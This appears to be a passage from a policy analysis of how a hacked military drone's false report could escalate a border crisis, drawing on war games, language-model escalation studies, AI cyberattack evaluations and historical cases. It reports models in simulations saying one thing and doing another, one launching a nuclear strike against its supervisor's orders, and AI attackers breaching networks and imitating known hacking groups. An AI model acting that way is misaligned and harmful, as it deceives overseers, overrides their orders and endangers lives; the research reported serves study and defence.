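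But other teams responded to the weakness by giving up control. They gave lower-ranking commanders advance permission to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbor had only hacked the command system. These measures would ensure that a hack couldn't prevent retaliation, but would also make an accidental launch more likely.

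Ardovia could make a similar mistake with its artillery. If its generals feared that Belmark might cut their communications, they might let each battery fire on a drone's report without asking headquarters. The batteries could then keep fighting after a successful hack, but fewer people could catch a false report.

The game also suggests why Belmark's officers might use their access to the drone. In the more intense crisis, 82% of teams hacked the other side when only they could, and 92% did when both sides could. Many players were confident in the hack, although the researchers had told them that nobody knew how long it would work. Just over 30% of the teams without a hack included one in their plans anyway. Many players also considered hacking less escalatory than other options because it was covert. Belmark's officers likewise expect their deception to stay hidden and its effects to stay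 small.

However, some teams planned to combine hacking with force. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces in the more intense crisis, 39 intended to hack them, and 19 of those also planned other kinds of attack. Schneider and her colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a hack is more dangerous than fear of being hacked.

The game's designers deliberately gave players an unrealistically powerful hack, and many of the players were not experts. Unlike in the scenario, the players knew about their weakness in advance, and the hack would have silenced their command system. Ardovia's commander suspects nothing and his drone seems to work, so restraint that depends on a warning won't help his army.

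Autonomous systems can make a crisis worse without being hacked. In a war game that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of such systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also showed resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. Ardovia might likewise give its drones more autonomy to show Belmark its resolve, which would remove the crew members who could have questioned a false report. But RAND's work was exploratory, and one game can't show how often this would happen.

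Players may react less to a rival's AI than to problems with their own. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategy.

### An AI weapon that misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the game most similar to Ardovia's mistake. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had ordered its use regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Finally,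 they planned a response to China, which wanted to escalate in some games and preserve the status quo in others.

China's attitude affected what the teams did. The researchers also varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training and detected no effect from either, although 48 teams might be too few to reveal a moderate one.

Teams that had acted aggressively before the accident had a 94% chance of acting aggressively after it. For teams that had acted to de-escalate, the chance was still 65%. So knowing that their own weapon had caused the harm did not make most teams conciliatory. But the weapon misfired in every game, so the results can't show whether the accident made teams more or less aggressive.

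If Ardovia's government behaved this way, it might prepare for retaliation instead of concentrating on an apology, and Belmark could easily mistake those preparations for a second attack. But the American players knew from the start that their weapon had failed, while Ardovia's leaders might still believe the launchers had been real, which would give them even less reason to apologize.

### Early games with language models

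Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate the teams. These models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far behind current ones. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. The researchers found no significant difference in what a team did when they described all its members as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". If Ardovia's staff used such a model to predict how Belmark would respond, the prediction might be much the same whether Belmark's leaders were cautious or reckless.

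*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of models as national leaders. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that version of GPT-4 escalated most. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

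All five models are now more than three years old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar problems in 12 later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

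### Making a model less aggressive

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control much of this behavior. They ran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024 with little safety training. They tested the effect of lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Separately, they tested adding fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions, asking it to write its thoughts on a particular question before acting. The game scored each action, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

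| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model asked to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model asked to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without these changes, the simulated countries took about six nuclear actions in total over ten runs, but they took none when the model had to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

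Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used only one model and escalation still rose during the 14 days under every setting. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would presumably have scored very well.

These changes would only partly help Ardovia. A model required to consider de-escalation might suggest looking for the launchers again before firing. But a lower temperature would mainly make the model more consistent, including when a false report leads it to give bad advice. And if 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, an attacker who could edit its instructions might make it more aggressive just as easily.

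### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4 is now about 18 months old, and the other two are about a year old. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

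The models often announced one thing and did another. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent's demands, although some reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne found that GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had plenty of time but would use strategic nuclear weapons if it was otherwise going to lose at the deadline. There were few games, but the results suggest that an army should test an AI adviser under the time pressure it will face in use. A model that seems cautious in a long planning exercise might behave differently when a commander has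 only minutes to decide.

Payne's game also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or a subordinate acting without orders. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, so the action looked deliberate to its opponent. The shelling would look deliberate to Belmark's public for the same reason.

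One model wrote that its opponent's inconsistent signals suggested either deception or poor impulse control, and that "we should assume the former". A single remark can't show how often models reason this way, but if Belmark's advisers did, they would find Ardovia's account of the hacking even harder to believe.

Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain his models. In the nuclear command game, only 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons even in the more intense crisis. These results are hard to compare because the games had different rules, and every one of Payne's ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, described his work as more careful than most of the headlines about it, and objected to the idea that such games prove that AI will necessarily cause escalation.

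More cautious advice is not always safer. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a 2024 game in which an AI team responded to China more cautiously than a human team did. The human team chose not to defend two small islands by force, but it sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and said it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down against the human team but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team. If the launchers on the border were real, an adviser that always recommended waiting could get people in the Ardovian town killed.

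### Newer tests

Researchers have continued to test models since Payne's study. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models in six roles in a crisis over Greenland and compared their actions with those of real governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson used AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, a situation much like Ardovia and Belmark's. They concluded that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

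One reason is that small changes to a test can produce different decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what the models decided. Its own tests therefore run each question repeatedly and shuffle the order of the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

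Many of these tests also give a model more freedom than a real adviser would have. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this, since real crisis exercises have fixed roles, limited options and a set schedule for decisions. Ardovia's commander would probably ask an AI adviser a narrow question, such as which battery could reach the launchers soonest. A model could answer that correctly without checking whether the launchers exist.

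### How close the games come to the scenario

The games differ from the scenario mainly in what the players know:

| Event | What went wrong | What the responsible side or the victim knew |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft shot down over a US ally | An enemy missile hit it | The victim knew who had fired |
| Weakness in nuclear command | An enemy could block a launch | The potential victim knew about the weakness |
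| AI weapon misfires near Taiwan | The weapon hit Chinese militia | The responsible side knew that it had malfunctioned |
| Accidents in Payne's game | An action was stronger than intended | Only the responsible side knew that it was an accident |
| The scenario | A hacked drone reports launchers that do not exist | Ardovia does not know that the report is false |

*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which deals more directly with blame because it involves a cyberattack of unknown origin. But such an attack is at least recognizable as an attack, whereas Ardovia would first have to realize that one had taken place.

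The calming effect of drones applies when the drone is the only loss. It might well restrain Ardovia if Belmark shot down the drone, or captured it as Iran captured the RQ-170. It would do little to prevent escalation if a hijacked drone crashed into Ardovian soldiers or led Ardovia to kill Belmark's border guards, because people would have died.

Belmark's position after the shelling is closer to that of the teams that lost a crew. Those teams recommended strikes but tried to keep them limited, and one chose to hit a single missile site. Belmark's shelling of one Ardovian battery would be similar. The comparison isn't exact, because Katunia shot down the aircraft deliberately, whereas Ardovia would say that a hacked drone had misled it. Belmark's military intelligence would also know that this was true. None of these games tested whether its officers would admit it to their government in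 time to prevent retaliation.

Researchers could test this by adapting Lin-Greenberg's game. Ardovian teams would receive a false drone report, and some would also be warned that the drone might have been hacked. Belmark's teams would then respond to the deaths of the border guards, but only some would be told what their own intelligence service had done. Comparing the teams could show whether the warning keeps Ardovian teams from striking, and whether knowing their own service's role keeps Belmark's teams from striking back.

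## The scenario worked through from first access to crisis

Nobody has yet played Ardovia's crisis as a war game, but one can work through it on paper. At each step, someone has to make a decision, usually in much less time than the attacker had to prepare for it. The times below are assumptions chosen to fit launchers that can stop, fire and drive away within minutes.

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | Time available |
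|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Belmark's intelligence service | Whether to break in, and where | Months |
| Falsehood | The officer running the operation | What the drone will report, and when | Days or weeks |
| Belief | Ardovia's watch officer | Whether to pass the report on as a threat | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Action | The Ardovian commander | Whether to fire | About 10 minutes |
| Blame | Both governments | Whom to accuse | Hours, though proof may take months |
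| Response | Belmark's leaders | Whether to retaliate | One night |

### Getting into the drone

Belmark needs a way into the drone, its data link or its ground station, and Ardovia must not notice the intrusion before the evening of the false report. The public record gives this step only weak support. Iran's claim about the RQ-170 and the usual explanation of the Baltic incidents both concern navigation, and no public case shows a state changing what an enemy's drone reported.

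AI has reduced the human effort the attempt takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far, in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The AI Security Institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. In April, the first model to finish an easier test network had done so in only 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported at the time.

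The conditions favored the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Money would hardly limit Belmark, since 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 at the median price. The risk of discovery would limit it more, because one clumsy attempt on a real network could alert Ardovia and end the operation.

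A simulated company network also differs from a drone fleet in several ways. An intruder can work on office computers around the clock, but can reach a drone in flight only through a radio link, which should be encrypted. The control station may have no internet connection. Models' training data includes a great deal about common office software and much less about the software of military drones, most of which is secret. Zero Energy tested only whether a model could break in, but Belmark must also keep the drone flying normally while sending a forged picture that matches the road, the weather and the time of day.

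An experiment with an older model suggests that a network's layout strongly affects how far an AI attacker gets. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks while another AI defended them. On a company network, the attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of 10 attempts. On a network from a military intelligence exercise, which had strict barriers between its parts, all 10 attempts failed or ended in stalemate. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops AI security tools, and a newer model might get further. Still, success against a company network is poor evidence that an AI could take over a military network with strict internal barriers.

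Results from other tests are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges involving attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the most difficult category. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. A system that runs machinery is probably more like a drone's ground station than an office network is.

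Belmark would also need a capable model without safeguards. If it could not build or steal one, it might only have to wait for a model that anyone can download to become capable enough. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. It later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this might not hold for the latest jump in ability.

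AI therefore probably helps Belmark more against the ordinary computers that Ardovia's army and its suppliers use than against the drone itself. This fits what British officials have seen so far. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have increased since September, but that none exploited new weaknesses.

### Why Belmark would invent a threat

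After gaining access, the officer running the operation has to decide what false intelligence to plant. Deceivers often want an enemy to think they are weaker or farther away than they are. Belmark instead wants Ardovia to see launchers that do not exist, which is strange because Ardovia may attack them.

States have exaggerated threats before, sometimes to hold enemy forces in the wrong place. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince Germany that an army in southeast England would land near Calais. German divisions waited there for weeks after the Normandy landings. Belmark's plan to make Ardovia move its guns is a small version of this. But the Allies were already at war, and a German attack on the imaginary army would have done them little harm. Belmark is at peace, and an Ardovian attack on its imaginary launchers could kill border guards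 nearby and start a war.

A state may also want to look too dangerous to attack. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept weapons inspectors out. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because its leaders believed he was hiding weapons he no longer had.

Finally, some people in Belmark might want Ardovia to strike. A faction that wants a war but needs the other side to start it would accept the deaths of a few guards. This motive explains the false report best, but if both governments want peace, the faction would have to be acting without its government's knowledge.

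In the scenario, Belmark's officers have misjudged the risk. Suppose Belmark gains 1 from learning the positions of Ardovia's guns and loses 50 if Ardovia strikes. The deception is then worthwhile only if the chance of a strike is below about 2%. The officers may not weigh this honestly, since they would get the credit for success while the guards would bear the risk of failure. They may not warn the guards either, because a sudden withdrawal from the border could reveal the operation.

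They may also assume that Ardovia will react as they intend. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study of how surveillance technology affects crises, Hersman, Younis and colleagues cite the political scientists Robert Jervis and Mira Rapp-Hooper, who observed that people tend to expect others to understand their actions as intended. Belmark's officers see the launchers as a reason for Ardovia to move its guns, but the Ardovian commander sees them as a reason to fire those guns.

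### The decision to fire

Ardovia's watch officer sees the report first and has two or three minutes to decide whether to call it a threat. Belmark can succeed only if no other sensor is watching that road and the officer finds it plausible that launchers are there. An officer could easily believe that during a border crisis. The experiments on trust suggest that a soldier who can check a picture often catches the software's mistakes, but that check may not help here because the picture itself is forged.

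The commander then has about ten minutes, and he doesn't need to be sure the report is true. Suppose the launchers, if real, would kill 40 people in the town, and a mistaken strike would kill 10 people across the border. If he counts only those deaths, firing saves lives on average when the launchers are more than 20% likely to exist. The chance was 41% in the earlier example with a possible hijacking, so he fires.

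Now suppose he also counts a 5% chance that a mistaken strike starts a war in which 5,000 people die. That adds 250 expected deaths to a mistaken strike, so he should fire only if he is about 87% sure. An imperfect forgery may therefore be enough for Belmark if the commander is thinking about the town and not about the war. His job encourages this, because he is responsible for the town, while avoiding a war is mainly his government's responsibility. His government may not hear about the launchers until after he has fired.

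Strategists have long worried about this kind of pressure. Hersman and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Each side fears that the other will strike first, knows that the other has the same fear, and so has a reason to go first itself. Hersman and colleagues also describe a pathway to escalation they call provocation, which can begin when one side mistakes the other's spying for preparation to attack, or when fast and precise surveillance offers a chance to strike first. Ardovia's drone gives its commander such a chance by giving him something to aim at, which a rumor of launchers would not.

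### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

The best-known case of a government using force after a mistaken report of an attack comes from the Vietnam War. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox, which was collecting intelligence off their coast. Two nights later, in bad weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack and fired for hours at what they saw on radar.

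The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful and that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. He recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. Later he cabled that he was certain the original ambush had been real. President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes on television about ten hours after Herrick's first warning. Three days after the supposed attack, Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. Historians now generally agree that there was no attack on August 4.

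The National Security Agency had intercepted North Vietnamese messages that helped to convince Johnson's advisers. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, later found that it had misread them, since the boats' crews were mostly dealing with the damage from August 2. He also found that the agency had left most of the contrary evidence out of its reports. Washington did check a second source, but that source described a different event. Ardovia could make the same mistake if it intercepted talk of launchers that Belmark keeps elsewhere.

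The case supports the scenario's third and fourth steps, belief and action, even though nobody forged anything. It also suggests that extra time would not necessarily save Ardovia. Johnson had most of a day, and waiting until the next morning would have put almost nobody in danger. But he was running for election, had not retaliated for the first attack, and had advisers who already favored bombing North Vietnam. Some historians think the administration was looking for a reason to act. If so, the mistaken report had more effect on when the first air strikes happened than on whether the United States went to war.

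It also shows how a covert operation can start a confrontation. Days before the first attack, South Vietnamese boats had raided North Vietnamese islands with American support. North Vietnam probably connected the raids with the destroyer, although the destroyer was there to gather signals intelligence. This is the other part of what Hersman and colleagues mean by provocation.

### Blame and Belmark's response

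By midnight, both governments know that Ardovian shells have killed Belmark's guards. Ardovia's ministers do not know whether the launchers were real. Belmark's public is sure there were no launchers, because nobody living near the road saw any.

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) argued that people see what they expect to see, and tend to think another government's behavior is more planned and coordinated than it is. Belmark's ministers would therefore be inclined to read the shelling as a decision by the Ardovian government, though one officer made it in ten minutes. If Ardovia's ministers found the hack, they might assume that Belmark's whole leadership had ordered it, though the leaders may have known nothing about it.

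Belmark's military intelligence knows what happened, and whether it tells ministers may be the most important decision of the night. If it does, they have a good private reason for restraint. But they cannot explain it to the public without admitting that their own service got the guards killed, so they might well retaliate and keep quiet. Something similar happened in 1964, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the US Navy had played no part in the South Vietnamese raids and was not aware of them. The senators then voted without knowing why North Vietnam might have felt threatened.

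In the scenario, Belmark's leaders choose to shell one Ardovian battery. The exchange could easily stop there. India and Pakistan have fired across the line that divides Kashmir for years, killing soldiers and villagers, but most of those exchanges did not escalate. NATO also showed restraint over the Baltic drones, although far fewer people were hurt.

The political scientist Barry Posen has explained how such an exchange might grow even though both governments want it to end. His article *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) warned of pressures that could drive leaders toward decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". The article is about northern Europe, where NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines might also have endangered the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) presents this kind of escalation as something that naturally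 accompanies conventional war and can happen without a mindless accident or a wish to use nuclear weapons.

Suppose the battery that Belmark shells stands next to a radar that warns Ardovia of air attacks. Belmark's gunners see the battery as a fair target for a limited reprisal. But the shelling also disables the radar, so Ardovia loses part of its warning system in the middle of a crisis and has to wonder whether Belmark did this on purpose to prepare for a bombing raid. Hersman and colleagues describe a related problem called entanglement, which arises when the same satellites, radars or missiles serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so neither side can tell which one the other is attacking. If Ardovia and Belmark had nuclear weapons, losing the radar would be far more dangerous.

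Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a Dutch study of the war in Ukraine, adds that a country's command and intelligence systems deteriorate under attack, leaving its leaders with too little information. This can make restraint harder to recognize. If Belmark stops firing after 20 shells, Ardovia, with a damaged radar and a drone fleet it no longer trusts, might not be able to tell a pause from preparation for a larger attack.

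*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the usual "rungs" of escalation. In this scenario, Ardovia goes from watching a road to shelling it in under 15 minutes, without first sending a protest or warning that might have prompted Belmark to say that the road was empty.

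A wider war would require allies to join. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that no Cold War proxy conflict led to a war between the great powers. It credits this to direct communication, hours in which to make decisions, patrons who could keep some distance from the states they supported, and red lines that both sides recognized. The paper expects AI to weaken some of these protections but doesn't estimate by how much. In Ardovia's case, allies would probably have days to decide whether to join, which is one reason to think the crisis would stay local.

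### Launchers that the drone hides

In another version, Belmark actually sends launchers to the border and makes the drone report an empty road. This suits an attacker much better, because it gives Ardovia no reason to shoot and because hiding one's forces is an ordinary aim of deception. This version also has more experimental support.

Nobody in Ardovia faces an urgent decision, because the column doesn't appear on the screen. The watch officer could send a second drone at any time in the hours before the column arrives, but has no particular reason to. But Belmark has to keep up the deception for much longer than a single false alarm would require. It must fool every sensor that passes over the route, and people in the villages along the road must not post pictures. The Stuxnet attackers reportedly managed something similar, but faking gauge readings in a sealed plant is easier than hiding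 a column on a public road.

An attack can surprise an army that has watched the enemy prepare for it. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egypt and Syria build up large forces but mostly explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise, because its analysts believed Egypt was not ready for war. Both countries attacked on October 6.

Hersman and colleagues describe a third pathway, information complexity, that fits this case. People with more information than they can process may fail to decide in time, or may fall back on what they already believe. Some officials distrust new technology whatever it reports, while others trust it so much that they don't check its reports independently. An Ardovian officer who trusts the drones might dismiss a farmer's phone call about trucks on the road.

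If Belmark attacks, the drone will have helped it win the first day. But Belmark may only want the launchers in place as a threat, in which case the most dangerous moment is when Ardovia finds them. Ardovia would discover the weapons and the hacking together and reasonably conclude that Belmark had been preparing an attack. It would also have the coordinates of real launchers and a strong reason to hit them before they fired. The deception could then lead to the same pre-emptive strike as the false alarm, though Ardovia would have better evidence for it.

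### A third state that wants a war

Now suppose Belmark has done nothing. A third state, Corvia, wants its two neighbors to weaken each other. It takes control of an Ardovian drone and crashes it into an Ardovian barracks, killing several soldiers. It also leaves traces in the drone's software that point to Belmark.

During the Cold War, strategists called a similar danger catalytic war. They mainly feared that a small nuclear power would set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many thought the idea unworkable, but argues that digital deception makes it more plausible because the third party no longer needs its own nuclear weapon.

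In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, Johnson describes a false-flag attack that leads two rivals to blame each other. He expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst and investigate less carefully. His scenarios are invented, but he begins with a real incident from 2016, when a crude fake story on a website claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister responded with a threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defense ministry denied the story, and nothing more happened.

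Corvia's false trail might be convincing. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they work. Balassone and colleagues told their AI attackers to imitate five known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the AI's techniques appeared in the published profile of the group it was imitating. But all five imitations began in much the same way, and none used the custom malware that real groups often write. The experiment shows that one kind of clue is becoming unreliable, but attribution may still be possible because intelligence agencies have other evidence, including informants and intercepted messages.

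Ardovia's government has perhaps a day or two before public anger forces it to respond. Corvia needs full control of the drone, which is harder than sending it off course, and it needs Ardovia to disbelieve Belmark's denial. Ardovia is likely to do so at first, because Belmark would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty. But Corvia cannot stop the two governments from talking, and if they compare evidence, Corvia may end up with two angry neighbors. This risk to Corvia and the lack of any known case in which such a plot started a nuclear war are probably the main reasons to doubt this branch.

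If the drone crashes in a country allied with Ardovia, the ally has to decide whether to blame Ardovia or whoever interfered with the drone. The Baltic governments blamed Russia, partly because they trusted Ukraine. An ally that was already quarreling with Ardovia might not accept that someone else had been controlling the drone.

### A forgery discovered in time

In the last branch, before the guns fire, someone in Ardovia doubts that the launchers are real. The most famous example of such doubt is from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning center near Moscow, had only minutes to evaluate the alarm, and he told his superiors it was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

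Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said that he had not been certain. Much of the public account depends on his own recollections, which he first shared widely in the 1990s.

Petrov stopped a false report from moving up the chain of command at a very tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. He could not launch anything, though, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center credits a "human margin" with keeping 1983 from becoming "the last year of recorded history", which is too strong if it refers to Petrov alone.

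Ardovia's watch officer is in a similar position, but two of Petrov's reasons would help him less. The number of missiles Petrov saw was an accident of sunlight on clouds, whereas Belmark can choose a believable number of launchers. Ardovia's drone is also no longer new, and its months of accurate reports give the officer good reason to trust it. Only the third reason, the lack of confirmation from another kind of sensor, is as useful for detecting a forgery as for detecting an accident. The officer might phone a patrol near the border and learn that the road has been quiet all evening.

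For the deception to fail, Ardovia needs a second source within about ten minutes and an officer willing to delay the strike. Johnson mentions that software might also detect a forgery, or that the accused state could reassure its rival through diplomats or a private channel. Belmark could truthfully say that it has no launchers on that road, but Ardovia would have to ask first.

The crisis may continue even after Ardovia discovers the forgery. Hersman and colleagues point out that breaking into a network to spy on it looks much like breaking in to attack it, and that the two differ mostly in intent. Once Ardovia's engineers find that Belmark has broken into one drone, they have to assume that it may have broken into others, and perhaps into the air defenses too. Ardovia's generals might conclude that an invasion is close and put their forces on alert, which Belmark could see as preparation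 for an attack.

Ardovia could also say nothing and use the hacked drone against Belmark. Britain did something similar in the Second World War when it turned captured German spies into double agents and sent false reports through them. Ardovia might pretend to believe in the launchers, move a few dummy guns and watch what Belmark did next. But Belmark might mistake the dummies for real guns and shell them, and there could be soldiers nearby.

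## Safeguards and legal rules

In the version of the crisis that ends quietly, an Ardovian officer phones a patrol and learns that the road is empty. An army can depend less on that call by using technical safeguards at each stage between the drone and the commander. Each safeguard leaves gaps that the others have to cover.

| Safeguard | What it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted satellite navigation | Diversion, and wrong coordinates for real objects | Controlled receivers and secret keys |
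| Navigation without satellites | The same | Heavier, more expensive sensors and up-to-date maps |
| Authenticated data link | Takeover and falsified reporting by counterfeit radio messages | Looking after the keys |
| Signed sensor data | Falsified reporting with forged pictures | New cameras and more bandwidth |
| Mock attacks on the AI | Falsified reporting that exploits the recognition model | Months of testing |
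| Independent confirmation | Acting on a false report, however the attacker produced it | Minutes, and a second sensor |

### Navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Anyone can copy the civilian signals because their pattern is public, but generating the military ones requires a secret key. An attacker without the key can still jam the military signals, or record them and rebroadcast them with a delay, which shifts the calculated position without breaking the encryption.

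A military receiver that falls back on civilian GPS when jammed loses most of its protection. Some experts suspect this happened over Iran. Ardovia could set its receivers to report no position instead. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, now digitally signs the data in its free civilian signal, which helps small drones that cannot carry military receivers. But the signature protects the signal's content better than its timing, so rebroadcast signals can still mislead a drone.

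Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the drone is off by about 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift less but may be too heavy or expensive for a small drone. Matching the camera view to stored images corrects the drift, except at night or over snow and featureless fields.

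An attacker could defeat a comparison of the methods by shifting the position slowly enough to look like ordinary drift. When the methods disagree, the drone should mark its coordinates as uncertain so nobody uses them to aim a gun.

### The link and the camera

Encrypting a link stops Belmark from watching the video, but the link also needs authentication to stop Belmark from altering it. The sender calculates a short code from each message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards any message whose code doesn't match. A random guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. A counter in each message keeps Belmark from passing off a recording of yesterday's uneventful patrol as live video. The calculation takes very little computing power, but soldiers have to load the keys, change them, and cancel them whenever a drone crashes in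 enemy territory, as small drones often do.

Authentication doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the drone's computer, because the computer holds the key. Signed sensor data, the technical measure that best fits this scenario, deals with this by moving the key into the camera. A chip there signs each frame and its time before the main computer receives it. The attacker can then withhold pictures but cannot insert a forged one.

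Signing pictures works only if the original picture reaches a trustworthy machine that checks the signature. If the drone sends just a label and a small image, the check fails, because cropping or compressing a signed picture invalidates the signature. News organizations have a similar problem with edited photographs, and one standard, C2PA, has the editing software sign a record of its changes. On this drone, however, that software would run on the computer Belmark had hacked, so the record couldn't be trusted.

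Image signing also does not detect decoys. If Belmark parks a wooden launcher on the road, the camera will sign the picture just as it would sign a picture of a real one.

### Mock attackers

Mock attackers look for weaknesses in the recognition model, as in DARPA's SABER program, and can also test the communication links and sensors around it. An attack that fails in all 100 trials could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and a real enemy may use an attack that nobody tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered many landscapes.

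Retraining a model makes its earlier test results out of date. An army that retrains its models every few weeks cannot repeat a test that takes months for each new version, so it would need to run a short automatic test of known attacks on every version and a full test from time to time.
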